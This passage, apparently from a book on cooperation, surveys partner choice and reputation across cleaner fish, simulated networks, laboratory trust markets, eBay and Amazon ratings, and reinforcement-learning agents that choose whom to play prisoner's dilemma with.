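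Biologists had studied mate choice since Darwin. Male scorpionflies, for example, offer females dead insects. Females turn down small insects when many males have something to offer, but accept anything when few do. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, extended this reasoning to cooperation within and between species. They had hoped to borrow models from economics and mating research, but found none they could easily adapt.

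### Two classes of traders

Biological market theory describes two classes of traders, such as plants and the ants that guard them. Each class has something the other can use but cannot take by force, so members of the more plentiful class compete by offering better terms. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) point out in *Biological trade and markets* that an exchange may not happen even if it would benefit both sides, because one of them may have a better offer.

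In Noë and Hammerstein's first example, which is imaginary, a snake guards a nest in the desert, and a bird that shares the nest shades the eggs with its tail. The snake raises two eggs without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird can breed only in the snake's nest, where it raises five eggs with a short tail and three with a long one. If only one bird is available, the snake does best to accept it whatever the length of its tail, so the bird grows a short one.

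Now suppose two birds apply for one place. The snake takes the bird with the longer tail, or either one if they are equal. The rejected bird has grown its tail for nothing, which costs it the equivalent of one egg for a short tail and three for a long one. On average, the birds can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival grows a short tail | Rival grows a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tail** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
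| **Long tail** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game has the same payoffs as the parcel game, except that the temptation is 3 instead of 4. Each bird does better with a long tail whatever its rival does, so both grow one. Each then has an expected payoff of zero, while the snake raises six eggs instead of four. The snake gains from being able to choose its partner because the choice puts the birds in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

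In a larger market, the terms depend on the ratio of suppliers to choosers. Suppose a deal is worth 5 points to a supplier who makes little effort and 3 to one who makes a lot, and choosers can easily compare several offers. With 1.5 suppliers for every chooser, a low-effort supplier finds a partner about two-thirds of the time and expects 3.3 points, more than the 3 a high-effort supplier is certain to get. Above about 1.67 suppliers per chooser, high effort earns more on average. But if choosers have to inspect suppliers one at a time, and each inspection takes a lot of time or energy, they may accept the first supplier they find, so low effort can persist however many suppliers there are.

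Noë and Hammerstein, like Edgeworth, deliberately left out cheating. They thought this was reasonable when a trader can't take back what it has offered, such as food a plant has already grown for ants.

Cécile Fruteau and colleagues tested the effect of supply on two groups of wild vervet monkeys. In each group, only one low-ranking female could open a container of food for the others. After she began providing food, she received more grooming relative to how much she gave. The researchers then added a second container that another low-ranking female could open. The group no longer depended on the first female alone, and she lost part of her gain. Cognition and Culture's *Simian Oeconomicus* describes the work as a demonstration of a market among primates.

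### Cleaner fish and their clients

The best-studied biological market is on coral reefs. The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, known as its clients. It keeps to a territory of a few cubic meters, called a cleaning station, and may clean clients more than 2,000 times a day. But it prefers to cheat by eating the mucus that protects a client's skin. A client usually jolts when it loses mucus, so biologists count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat. Most clients don't eat fish, so they can't cheat in return by eating the cleaner.

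Some clients, called residents, can reach only one cleaning station, while choosy clients range over several. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report observations that Redouan Bshary made from two or three meters away at stations in the Egyptian Red Sea. When a resident and a choosy client asked for cleaning at the same time, the cleaner served the choosy one first in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners also abandoned a resident for a choosy client 51 times, but did the reverse only once. The choosy client was the smaller fish in 33 of these cases, so meal size alone does not explain the preference.

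Choosy clients do switch cleaning stations. Bshary and a colleague followed 13 long-nosed parrotfish for up to two hours each. After being cleaned, a typical parrotfish went back to the same station for its next cleaning 60% of the time, but it never went back after a cleaner had ignored it in favor of another client.

Choosy species might still get priority because they carry more parasites. To rule this out, Bshary and Grutter offered 12 captive cleaners two plastic plates with equal amounts of prawn (*Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*). The "resident" plate stayed until the cleaner had eaten from it. The experimenters removed the "choosy" plate if the cleaner started on the other one, so a cleaner could eat from both only by starting with the choosy plate. The cleaners had no clear preference in the first five trials, but in the next five, 10 of the 12 usually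 started with the choosy plate. The plates swapped roles the next day, and by the end of that day 11 of the 12 preferred the new choosy plate. A cleaner therefore only has to learn which meal will disappear if it waits, and doesn't need to understand competition.

### Leaving a cheat or punishing it

Cleaners can also give poor service by biting their clients. Bshary and Noë report no significant difference in how often cleaners bite residents and choosy clients once they compare species of similar size, although residents should be bitten more often if partner choice controlled cheating. Residents can defend themselves by chasing a cleaner that bites them. Biologists call this partner control, because the client changes the behavior of a partner it keeps. In the next cleaning after a chase, the typical rate of jolts was zero, compared with about five per 100 seconds on average. Parrotfish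 that had been bitten used partner choice instead, going to a different station about 90% of the time. Cleaners hardly ever bit predators, whether or not the predators had other stations to visit.

Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested both defenses, leaving and chasing, on 24 captive cleaners, which strongly preferred prawn to fish flakes. When any of eight cleaners ate prawn, the experimenters took the plate away for at least a minute. When any of another eight ate prawn, the experimenters chased the fish around the tank with the plate. After six rounds of training, both groups ate significantly less prawn than before, while the eight untrained cleaners ate even more. Leaving worked because the cleaner lost feeding time, so it should work less well at a busy station, where the next client is already waiting.

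Comparisons between species leave room for other explanations, so Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, studied a single species, the ornate butterflyfish, in French Polynesia. Some pairs had one cleaning station in their territory and others had as many as four. Cleaners gave priority to butterflyfish with a choice of stations, but cheated them just as often as those without one. The butterflyfish with a choice frequently chased cleaners that cheated instead of relying on the threat to leave.

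Zegni Triki and colleagues removed almost half the cleaners from a reef to test the prediction that a shortage of cleaners makes service worse. According to Bshary and Noë, in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, the remaining cleaners gave more attention to choosy clients, as expected, but did not cause more jolts, which are a sign of cheating. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, suggest that this is because a cleaner with plenty of clients is well fed, so extra mucus is not worth the risk of being chased or abandoned. In their experiments with live clients, well-fed cleaners cheated less than hungry ones, but in tests with plates this happened only when the preferred food was not too tempting. The shortage still hurt clients, which each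 got less cleaning and showed signs of anemia.

Bshary and Noë disagree about whether biting is cheating. Noë thinks some mucus may be part of a fair return for the cleaners' service when cleaners are in demand. Bshary calls every bite cheating because it harms the client, and because cleaners would become parasites if clients did nothing about the biting.

New partnerships also differ from those in models of anonymous markets, where a trust-building phase is needed when partners are easy to replace. When Bshary moved cleaners a few hundred meters to new stations, choosy clients treated them normally from the start. Resident clients, however, at first chased the newcomers without provocation in about a quarter of encounters. The newcomers avoided biting the residents and stroked them with their fins, which clients seem to like. A likely explanation is that residents cannot leave, so they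 have to show early that they will punish cheating.

### Competing to appear generous

Clients also watch how a cleaner treats others. Bshary and Noë report that clients almost always asked for cleaning after seeing a peaceful interaction, but only about 15% of the time after seeing a conflict. Cleaners seem to respond to this audience. They bit the current client less often as the number of choosy clients waiting increased, and this held in 15 of 16 client species. The number of residents waiting had no clear effect. Fish that arrived in a school jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 when the same species came alone, possibly because schooling fish would not leave without the school.

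The biologist Gilbert Roberts gave a general account of such behavior in *Competitive Altruism* (1998). Ordinary reciprocity gives each partner a reason to match what the other gives, but no reason to exceed it, so a pair can settle into giving each other very little. If people can see who is generous and choose partners accordingly, generous people attract generous partners. The stingy are left with one another and have a reason to give more. Giving 3 points to a stranger who will never repay them is then worthwhile if it attracts a partner who brings an extra point a month for more than three months. Pat Barclay emphasizes in *Strategies for Cooperation in Biological Markets, Especially for Humans* (2013) that a person must be a better partner than their rivals to be chosen, so how much they must give depends on what others give.

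This competition can leave the animals worse off in total. The snake and the two birds in the desert would together have the equivalent of eight eggs if both birds grew short tails, but they have only six if both grow long ones. The long tails gain the snake two eggs but lose the birds four between them, because the rejected bird has also used resources to grow a long tail that shades nobody.

Competition rewards display over help when onlookers can't tell how useful an act is, or when they see only the acts they are meant to see. A lavish party, for example, may advertise wealth just as effectively as a useful gift. Bshary described deception among cleaner fish in *Biting Cleaner Fish Use Altruism to Deceive Image-Scoring Client Reef Fish* (2002). Some cleaners that cheated often were especially kind to their smallest clients, from which they had little to gain, and then bit the larger clients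 that this attracted. Even a sincerely generous individual may become less generous after being chosen, unless the partner can still leave.

### Networks whose links change

In most animal markets, a trader deals with one partner at a time, but people usually have several partners, who may also deal with one another. *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* (Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues, 2007) simulates a population in which players build such a network themselves. Each player either cooperates with all its current partners or cheats them all, and its earnings are reduced by an amount that rises with the number of partners. Players don't plan ahead, but occasionally a player copies whoever earned the most in the last round among itself and its partners.

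Players also occasionally reconsider a link. Either player can cut it alone, and does so if the partner brings in fewer points than the link takes away, but a new link needs the consent of both. In one version, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point, mutual cheating gives each 0.1, a cheated player gets 0, and a player with k partners loses 0.05k² points. The tenth partner adds 0.95 points to that loss and the eleventh adds 1.05, so a cooperator will keep up to ten cooperative partners. It will drop any partner that cheats it, and a cheat will keep at most one other cheat.

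With the settings Hanaki and colleagues used to test population size, there was little cooperation among 100 players. Cooperation rose sharply as the population grew and leveled off at around 1,000 players. But a large population alone was not enough. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, an average of 27% of players cooperated, with 37% when each link took a large deduction from a player's payoff and 19% when the deduction was small. Large deductions keep the number of partners small, and in a large population a player's few partners are unlikely to be connected to one another.

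Suppose a player gets 1.2 points for cheating a cooperator, and a lone cheat links to a cooperator who has three other cooperative partners.

| | Cheat's payoff | Central cooperator's payoff | Other cooperators' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat linked only to the central cooperator | 1.15 | 2.20 | 0.95 |
| Cheat linked to all four cooperators | 4.00 | 2.20 | 0.80 |

In the first case, the cheat sees a partner earning more and may copy that partner by cooperating, which Hanaki and colleagues call recruitment. In the second, the cheat earns the most, so the cooperators may copy it. Cheats are easier to recruit when they have few partners, and they are likely to have few because cooperators keep dropping them.

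### Why less information helped

Players in this model can meet new partners at random or through existing ones. When two players meet through a mutual partner, each learns what the other did in the last round. These introductions lowered cooperation. Hanaki and colleagues attribute about three-fifths of the drop to the tighter clusters that introductions create and two-fifths to the information. Even when all meetings were random, telling players about each other's last move lowered the share of cooperators by about 9 percentage points.

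A cooperator who knows that a stranger cheats will refuse the link, so the cheat has no successful cooperator to copy. Without that information, some cooperators risk linking to a cheat. They lose a little until they cut the link, but sometimes the cheat copies them and starts cooperating before they do.

This result is compatible with the case for public records, which depends on merchants foreseeing the loss of customers. Hanaki's players can only imitate, so information keeps cheats away from good examples to copy without giving them a reason to reform. The result would probably not carry over to people who understand that they will lose partners if they cheat.

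Blind trust in strangers did not help either. Cooperation was 5 to 13 percentage points higher when players judged strangers only by their experience with other strangers than when they also counted their experience with established partners. As in the simple example with MOTH and hit and run, cheats make up a large share of those looking for a partner, so players who judged by strangers alone had more realistic expectations and took on fewer partners.

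In fixed groups, cooperation usually becomes harder as the group grows. If everyone interacts with everyone else, a cheat always earns more than a cooperator, and in a larger group each person's contribution makes less difference to what she gets back. In Hanaki's network, a larger population adds potential partners, but the cost of links means each player still has only a handful to watch. She can also drop one partner without hurting the rest, which the ten villagers with a common pot cannot do.

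Tight clusters also have the opposite effect in fixed networks, where they protect cooperators by keeping most of their dealings among themselves. When players can cut links, dropping cheats already provides much of that protection, and a cluster mainly gets in the way of recruitment. Links that take more out of players' payoffs encourage cooperation, but they can leave players with less even when more of them cooperate.

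## Evidence from laboratory markets and online ratings

In most real markets, a trader with many possible partners also has a reputation that some of them know about, so it is hard to tell whether the choice of partners or the reputation keeps him honest. Experimental economists can vary one without the other in small artificial markets, where they control how many partners each person can choose from and how much anyone learns about them. The participants are usually students, who are paid according to the points they earn.

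### Buyers who pay in advance

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), seven buyers and ten sellers traded for 15 rounds. A buyer offered a price and named the quality he wanted, from 1 to 10. The seller who accepted could then choose any quality and received the full price regardless. Each extra unit of quality earned the buyer 10 points and reduced the seller's earnings. Everyone kept the same identification number throughout, so a buyer could return to a seller who had treated him well, but he never learned how she had treated other buyers.

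Average quality was 6.9. If all sellers had been purely selfish, they would have delivered the minimum in round 15, and by backward reasoning cooperation would have failed from the start. Buyers began most trades with a private offer to one particular seller, the two sides shared the gains about equally, and buyers dropped sellers who delivered poor quality. In every round, at least three sellers went without a trade, so being dropped was a serious threat.

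*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) then reversed the numbers to ten buyers and seven sellers, so a seller who had cheated could always find a new buyer who knew nothing about it. In theory, being able to replace a buyer so easily should weaken cooperation. Including control groups, 493 students in Zurich took part in the two studies.

| | 7 buyers, 10 sellers | 10 buyers, 7 sellers |
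|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Average price | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Trades within relationships of six rounds or more | 45% | 23% |
| Sellers' acceptance of repeat offers from their last buyer | 98% | 72% |

Sellers with more choice left more often, usually for a buyer who offered at least as much. Fewer relationships lasted, but the drop varied so much between sessions that it could be due to chance. Quality hardly changed. Brown and colleagues think this is because two effects canceled out. Sellers had less to fear from losing a buyer, but they also received higher prices, and many people repay a generous price with better quality. The higher prices left buyers with less profit, which works out at an average of about 29 points per trade in the first market and 13 in the second.

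In another version with ten buyers and seven sellers, the experimenters changed everyone's identification number each round, so nobody could deliberately return to a partner. Quality still averaged 4.9, so something other than the hope of repeat business must have kept it above the minimum. When traders could recognize each other, quality averaged 6.7, so repeat business still mattered even though sellers could easily replace a buyer. It probably mattered less than when sellers were plentiful, because quality fell earlier and further as the last round approached.

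The experiment also shows how the risk of cheating limits price competition. When the experimenters forced sellers to deliver the promised quality, going from too many sellers to too few raised the average price by 39.7 points. Without enforcement, it rose by 14.1 points. When sellers were plentiful, buyers could have pushed prices down but chose to pay more, because low prices brought low quality.

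### Separating competition from information

The Zurich markets varied the number of alternatives but gave buyers no records. *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) varied both in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honor or abuse that trust. When the second players were anonymous, they behaved badly and few people trusted them. Making them identifiable, so that they could build a reputation, quadrupled the gains from trade, but only to a third of what was possible, which implies that the anonymous market achieved about a twelfth.

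Giving players everyone's complete history had no further effect, but competition combined with even a little information almost eliminated the problem. A likely explanation is that a customer with no choice of seller can respond to a bad report only by not buying, while a customer with a choice can buy from a better seller. The bad seller then loses the sale to a rival at no loss to the customer.

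Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels (2008), in *How Social Reputation Networks Interact with Competition in Anonymous Online Trading*, ran laboratory versions of online markets in which sellers could fail to deliver. They varied the form of competition and whether traders met repeatedly or only once. Among traders who met only once but could see feedback, competition usually increased honesty and always increased the total gains from trade. One reason was that buyers cared more about reputation than price. If buyers had simply taken the lowest price, competition would have favored cheats, who can afford to undercut honest sellers.

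Competition on price can still have mixed effects. In Huck, Ruchala and Tyran's *Pricing and Trust*, sellers who set their own prices charged low prices and delivered high quality when they had competitors, while monopolists charged high prices and delivered low quality. Huck and colleagues then imposed a fixed price between the two levels. Among monopolists, this lowered the price, and overall efficiency rose by half. Efficiency also rose among competing sellers, even though their price went up. This fits the theory that sellers need some profit on honest trade for a good reputation to be worth keeping.

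The results do not hold everywhere. In *When No Bad Deed Goes Punished*, Davies and Fafchamps (2015) ran a version of the Zurich game, presented as hiring, with 304 university students in Accra, Ghana. Workers chose one of three effort levels, which gave the employer 5, 20 or 40 points and reduced the worker's own points by 0, 2 or 6. Some games had one employer and one worker. Others had three of each, and employers saw either only their own past workers' behavior or everyone's record. This design separates the effect of more partners from the effect of shared information.

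Neither made a significant difference. Many workers put in little effort, and employers kept offering them high wages. *When no bad deed goes punished* (Davies and Fafchamps, 2021) compared Ghana with the United Kingdom. The British students behaved much like the students in Zurich. They rewarded high effort, punished low effort with lower offers, and shared the gains. In Ghana, workers whose wages fell tended to work even less, so employers gained nothing by punishing them, and on average employers earned nothing. Second sessions in Ghana gave the same result.

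This is consistent with theory, because mutual cheating is always an equilibrium too. Still, the result comes from one group of students in Ghana playing five rounds at a time, and Davies and Fafchamps don't suggest that real employers there behave this way.

### Changing partners in a network

Hanaki and colleagues simulated networks in which players imitated successful partners and dropped unprofitable ones. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis tested how people behave. They recruited 785 people online for 40 sessions. In each round, a player could pay 50 units per neighbor to give each neighbor 100, or keep everything. As in Hanaki's model, players had to treat all their neighbors the same way.

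Some groups kept the same network throughout, while others got a randomly reshuffled one every round. In the remaining groups, players could sometimes cut or form a link with another person after learning what that person had done in the last round. Cooperation stayed fairly steady when players could reconsider 30% of all pairs each round. It declined when they could reconsider only 10%, and also in the fixed and reshuffled networks.

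Players learned a potential neighbor's last move before deciding, so these results reflect the combined effect of choice and information. We can't infer from them what would have happened if people could cut links but had to choose new neighbors without this information.

More cooperation also doesn't always mean larger gains. In *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues, 2018), the same people played similar games with and without an option to leave. Pairs generally earned less in total when leaving was possible, although the effect depended strongly on the payoffs. Earlier studies, which had mostly looked at how often people cooperated, concluded that the option helped.

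The parcel game shows how both can be true. Suppose half of all traders cooperate when they have to play. A randomly matched pair then earns 2.5 points on average. Now suppose traders can stay out, and half of the cheats do. If either partner stays out, both get nothing. Two-thirds of the remaining players are honest, so the cooperation rate has risen. But the average pair earns only 1.75 points, because nearly half of the pairs no longer trade. Honest traders do slightly better, averaging 0.75 points instead of 0.5, but each cheat who stays out loses the 2 points he averaged when he had to play.

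### Choosing a partner by appearance

People who have no record of a stranger's past behavior may try to judge him by his looks. Myagkov and Orbell tested this with political science students at the University of Oregon. They planned sessions of 14 students, seven with red cards and seven with blue, who wore numbers and sat in view of one another. The students couldn't talk or make promises. They played 13 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, earning 5 points for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 8 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

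In the first five games, each student played with an unidentified member of the other group. These games measured how willing each student was to cooperate. Next, students picked partners freely, and several could pick the same person. Then they took turns choosing from those who were left. Finally, they bid points for partners in a sealed auction. Nobody found out what anyone else had done in particular games.

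The two sets of sessions had 132 and 102 students. The table compares students who never cooperated in the first five games with those who cooperated at least three times.

| | Never cooperated, first set | Cooperated at least 3 times, first set | Never cooperated, second set | Cooperated at least 3 times, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 99 | 13 | 73 | 14 |
| Nobody picked them | 7% | 23% | 8% | 21% |
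| More than one person picked them | 18% | 12% | 22% | 3% |
| Among the first half chosen in turn | 56% | 19% | 62% | 21% |
| Attracted an above-average bid | 54% | 46% | 59% | 21% |

Everyone earns more with a cooperative partner, yet the students preferred uncooperative ones under all three rules. Myagkov and Orbell had expected the students to do no better than chance at choosing partners, and ran the second set because the first surprised them so much. They concluded that people who intend to cheat are better at looking trustworthy than others are at detecting their intent.

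The five early games seem to have measured a real difference. In the later games, the 27 most cooperative students cooperated 78% of the time, and those who had never cooperated did so 6% of the time. But 27 people is a small sample for a claim about honest people in general. The sessions were also small, averaging 12 students in the first set and about 10 in the second, and choices within a session are not independent, because everyone is looking at the same few faces. If one cooperative student happened to look bored, six or seven people could all pass him over.

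The results also don't show that anyone deceived anyone. The students could do little to mislead each other except through their expressions and the way they sat, and Myagkov and Orbell could not say which cues mattered. People may have picked classmates who looked confident or friendly, and those classmates may have been less cooperative for some other reason. The students were also playing for class credit. The safest conclusion is that choosing partners by sight did not reward honesty here, so Tullock's argument needs a better source of information, such as conversation, experience or a record.

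### Why anyone reports a cheat

Reputation systems depend on customers to report bad treatment, but a customer who has decided never to go back to a dishonest builder gains nothing by taking the time to warn strangers about him. The easier it is to find another builder, the less reason she has to think about the first. Most review sites pay reviewers nothing, whereas the judge in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model gave victims a reason to complain by awarding damages to those who did.

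*Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants could never earn money by reporting on a partner. Students at the University of Michigan played two prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different stranger. If both players cooperated, they earned $10 each, and if both defected, they earned $5 each. A student who defected against a cooperator earned $11 and left the cooperator with $4. Everyone had to choose at the start whether to cooperate in both games or defect in both.

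After the first game, each student could report their partner's choice to the person that partner would play next, who could then change his own choice. The report was always true. Sending it cost a dollar, 50 cents, 5 cents or nothing, depending on the session. The reporter would never meet either person again.

When reporting cost money, 58.6% of cooperators who had met a defector paid to report him. When it was free, almost 90% reported him. Across all other pairings, only about 8% paid to report their partner, and no defector paid to report a cooperator. Raising the cost from 5 cents to a dollar had no consistent effect on how many people paid, so even a tiny charge seems to discourage some people, while others will pay quite a lot.

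Anger may explain part of this. Those who reported a defector said afterward that they felt angrier at him and more obliged to help his next partner than those who hadn't. In a separate session, students had to decide in advance whether they would pay 50 cents to report a defector if they met one. Only two of 11 cooperators said yes. In the ordinary sessions at the same price, six of nine paid after a partner had cheated them. The samples are small, but the results suggest that surveys asking people whether they would report a cheat might underestimate how many do.

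A student who cared only about money could work out how much reporting it would take to make honesty worthwhile. Cheating earns an extra dollar in each game, or 2 dollars in all. If somebody reports him, his next partner will defect, and he loses 6 dollars if that partner would otherwise have cooperated. An honest student can also benefit from a warning, because she loses a dollar less if she defects against a known defector. Let a be the share of students who cooperate and c the share of defectors whom someone reports. If nobody reports cooperators, honesty pays when

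6ac + (1 − a)c > 2, so c > 2/(1 + 5a).

If 60% cooperate, partners must report at least half of all defectors. With reports at a dollar each, 60.5% of students cooperated and partners reported 47% of defectors, just short of enough. With reports at 5 cents each, partners reported only 32% of defectors, when about 55% was needed. The overall rates are lower than 58.6% because defectors who met another defector were rarely reported.

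This threshold is high because a report could affect only one more game. In the parcel market, a permanent record had to catch only about 3.5% of thefts when partners were plentiful. Kamei and Putterman also guaranteed that reports were true, but a real customer can lie, so readers have to decide whether to believe her.

### The price of a good record on eBay

On the auction site eBay, a buyer normally pays a distant stranger before seeing the goods. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) describe eBay's feedback system as an attempt to reproduce word of mouth among people who don't know each other. Buyers can check a seller's ratings before bidding, so their bids should reflect how much they value a good record.

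*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), by Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether buyers pay more to a seller with an established reputation. An established seller of vintage postcards sold matched lots of cards, some under his usual name and some under new names he had created for the study. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more when they saw the established name. Using one seller avoided a problem with comparing the prices that different sellers receive, which is that experienced sellers may also take better photographs or answer questions faster.

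Suppose a lot sells for $10 under a new name and $10.81 under an established one, and the cards cost the seller $9. The good record raises his profit from $1 to $1.81. If he takes a buyer's money and sends nothing, he saves $9. If he then has to start again under a new name, he loses 81 cents on each sale until he has rebuilt his record. Ignoring any delay in receiving the money, he would lose by cheating once if rebuilding took more than about 11 sales. This assumes that one theft is enough to ruin his record, though, and buyers may be more forgiving.

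In a second part of the study, the seller used only new names and gave some of them one or two negative ratings. These ratings did not measurably reduce what buyers would pay. Ratings could still matter a lot, even though the premium for an established seller was only 8.1%. If ratings drive most cheats out of a market, buyers have less to fear from a newcomer, and the premium shrinks. The study also covered only inexpensive postcards from one seller, and buyers of more expensive goods might care much more about a seller's history.

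### Missing complaints and inflated scores

Resnick and Zeckhauser had earlier found that eBay buyers left feedback on about half of their purchases, though they had little to gain from it. According to Kamei and Putterman, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggested that people saw leaving feedback as something like a civic duty. But fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings were negative, which seems too low to reflect how often something went wrong.

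One explanation is that dissatisfied buyers left no rating. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that eBay sellers' ratings were 99.3% positive on average, and that more than half of the sellers had a perfect 100%. When they divided each seller's positive ratings by the number of sales, which counts the silent buyers, the average was 64%. This second figure predicted whether a seller's customers would have a bad experience better than eBay's published score, which left out the silent buyers.

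Some eBay buyers used to keep quiet about bad transactions because they feared the seller would give them a negative rating in return. eBay changed its rules in 2008 to prevent this. Buyers may also stay silent because they feel sorry for the seller or can't be bothered to complain.

A seller's record can mislead buyers even if only a few complaints are missing. Suppose a bad seller disappoints one buyer in five, but only a tenth of disappointed buyers complain. Complaints then follow 2% of his sales, and he has a 36% chance of making 50 sales without one. Buyers who see that record can't easily tell him from an honest seller.

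Scores can also rise over time without any improvement in service. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a large online market for freelance work, where the share of ratings with the maximum five stars rose from about a third in 2007 to about 85% in 2016. They argue that employers know a low rating can hurt a freelancer and want to avoid that. Once most freelancers get five stars, four stars looks like a complaint, so considerate employers give five. That makes four look even worse, and the ratings lose their value.

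Sellers buy other ratings. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 products on Amazon whose sellers had recruited fake reviewers in private Facebook groups (*The Market for Fake Reviews*, 2022). Sellers typically refunded the purchase price in return for a five-star review. Ratings and sales rose for a while. After the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, particularly for new products, which suggests that many of these sellers were hiding poor quality.

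Regulators still consider fake reviews a serious problem. An American rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling them, including those written by AI. A British law that took effect in April 2025 requires websites to take reasonable steps against them. Two months later, Amazon promised Britain's competition authority to do more about fake reviews and about "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches the good reviews of one product to a different one. Laws like these don't measure how many ratings are false.

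### Cheap new names

Even if every rating were honest, a cheat could abandon his record and open a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, everyone can see the full record attached to every name, but new names are free, so a cheat who changes his name looks exactly like an honest newcomer.

If established traders treated newcomers as well as they treated one another, a trader could always gain by cheating and then changing names, so they have to treat newcomers worse. In one arrangement, which Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues, established traders cheat a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway to earn honest treatment later.

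The parcel payoffs show how this works when newcomers are rare. In his first month, a newcomer sends sound goods and gets rubbish, so he ends up with −1 instead of the 2 points an established trader would get. An established trader who cheats another gains T − R, or 2 points, and has to start again next month under a new name, losing R − S, or 3. Honesty therefore pays if

δ(R − S) ≥ T − R, so δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

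With these payoffs, cheating loses more than it gains when the discount factor is above two-thirds. At 0.9, a cheat gains 2 points and loses 2.7. A newcomer also does better to cooperate in his first month, because sending rubbish would save him a point but bring him the same treatment again the next month.

When everyone follows the rule, nobody cheats and then changes names, so the only newcomers are honest ones, and each loses 3 points. The established trader who cheats the newcomer gains 2 of them, and nobody gets the other point. Friedman and Resnick showed that no arrangement can do substantially better than this as long as new names are free. Some suspicion of newcomers is therefore unavoidable, however good the records are. It serves the same purpose as the trust-building phase between strangers in an anonymous market, but here a newcomer goes through it only once, not with every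 partner.

Charging for names would also work. At a discount factor of 0.9, a fee of about 2.2 points would take away the gain from cheating and coming back the next month under a new name. But a fee large enough to stop a rich cheat may keep out an honest person with little money. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have a trusted third party issue each person a single name for each market, without revealing who holds it, so that traders could no longer discard a bad record by changing names.

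Letting sellers change names freely also limits how much a bad rating can hurt them. A seller will abandon a record that is worth less than a blank one, so the most he can lose is the difference in value between his current record and a newcomer's. For a new seller, that difference is close to zero. This may partly explain why one or two complaints did so little harm to the new postcard sellers on eBay, although buyers may also have thought that a new seller deserved a second chance.

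## Learning agents and language models with reputations and a choice of partner

Many of the Michigan students chose to pay to report a cheat, perhaps out of anger. Simple computer programs have no anger unless someone builds in something like it, so they can show whether a choice of partners is enough to make purely selfish players cooperate. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a less clean test because they learn from text written by people.

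### Programs that rate their partners

In an early test, Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion (1994), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, let programs choose and refuse opponents in much the way that Ashlock and colleagues later did, by rating one another and turning away anyone below a minimum. Each program updated its ratings after each game:

new rating = ω × old rating + (1 − ω) × latest payoff.

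The memory weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly past games lose influence. A program had to accept every offer from a player who met the minimum.

These settings determine how much cheating a program tolerates. Suppose the payoffs are Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, every rating starts at 3, ω is 0.7 and the minimum is 1.6. If a player cheats an honest program twice in a row, its rating drops to 2.1 and then to 1.47, and the program stops playing with it. A player who cheats in every second game is rejected after cheating for the third time. But the rating of a player who cheats in only one game out of three never falls below about 1.63, so the program never stops playing with it. The cheater averages 3.67 points a game, while the honest program averages 2.

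Two players who always cheat each earn 1 point a game and stop playing together after the fourth. If everyone cheats, everyone eventually runs out of acceptable partners. Some of these populations ended this way, with nobody playing.

After each tournament, the programs with the highest average scores survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. Cooperation emerged faster than when everyone had to play everyone else. Average scores also fell into two or more narrow bands, whereas without a choice of partners they were either close to the payoff for full cooperation or widely scattered. Ashlock and colleagues found some populations between full cooperation and complete isolation, in which players tended to cheat a few times and cooperate from then on.

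Each program's only information about the others came from its own games with them, which could be enough to control cheats in such small populations. In *A Trade Network Game with Endogenous Partner Selection*, Tesfatsion (1995) later gave buyers and sellers a similar way to choose and refuse each other.

### Agents that learn from experience

Evolution replaces unsuccessful programs, while reinforcement learning changes how a single program behaves, according to the rewards it receives. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a standard form of it called Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After collecting a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

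Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here η is the speed of learning, δ is the discount factor, set to 0.99, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The bracket is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. An agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but it picks at random 5% of the time when playing and 10% of the time when choosing a partner.

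Each agent had two neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. In every round, each agent saw what all the others had done in their last game, chose one of them, and played a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The chosen agent couldn't refuse, and a popular agent could play many games in one round. Agents earned points only from the games, with no extra reward for choosing well or cooperating.

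When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents soon learned to cheat and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners also learned to cheat at first, but their behavior, averaged over 14 runs, went through four phases.

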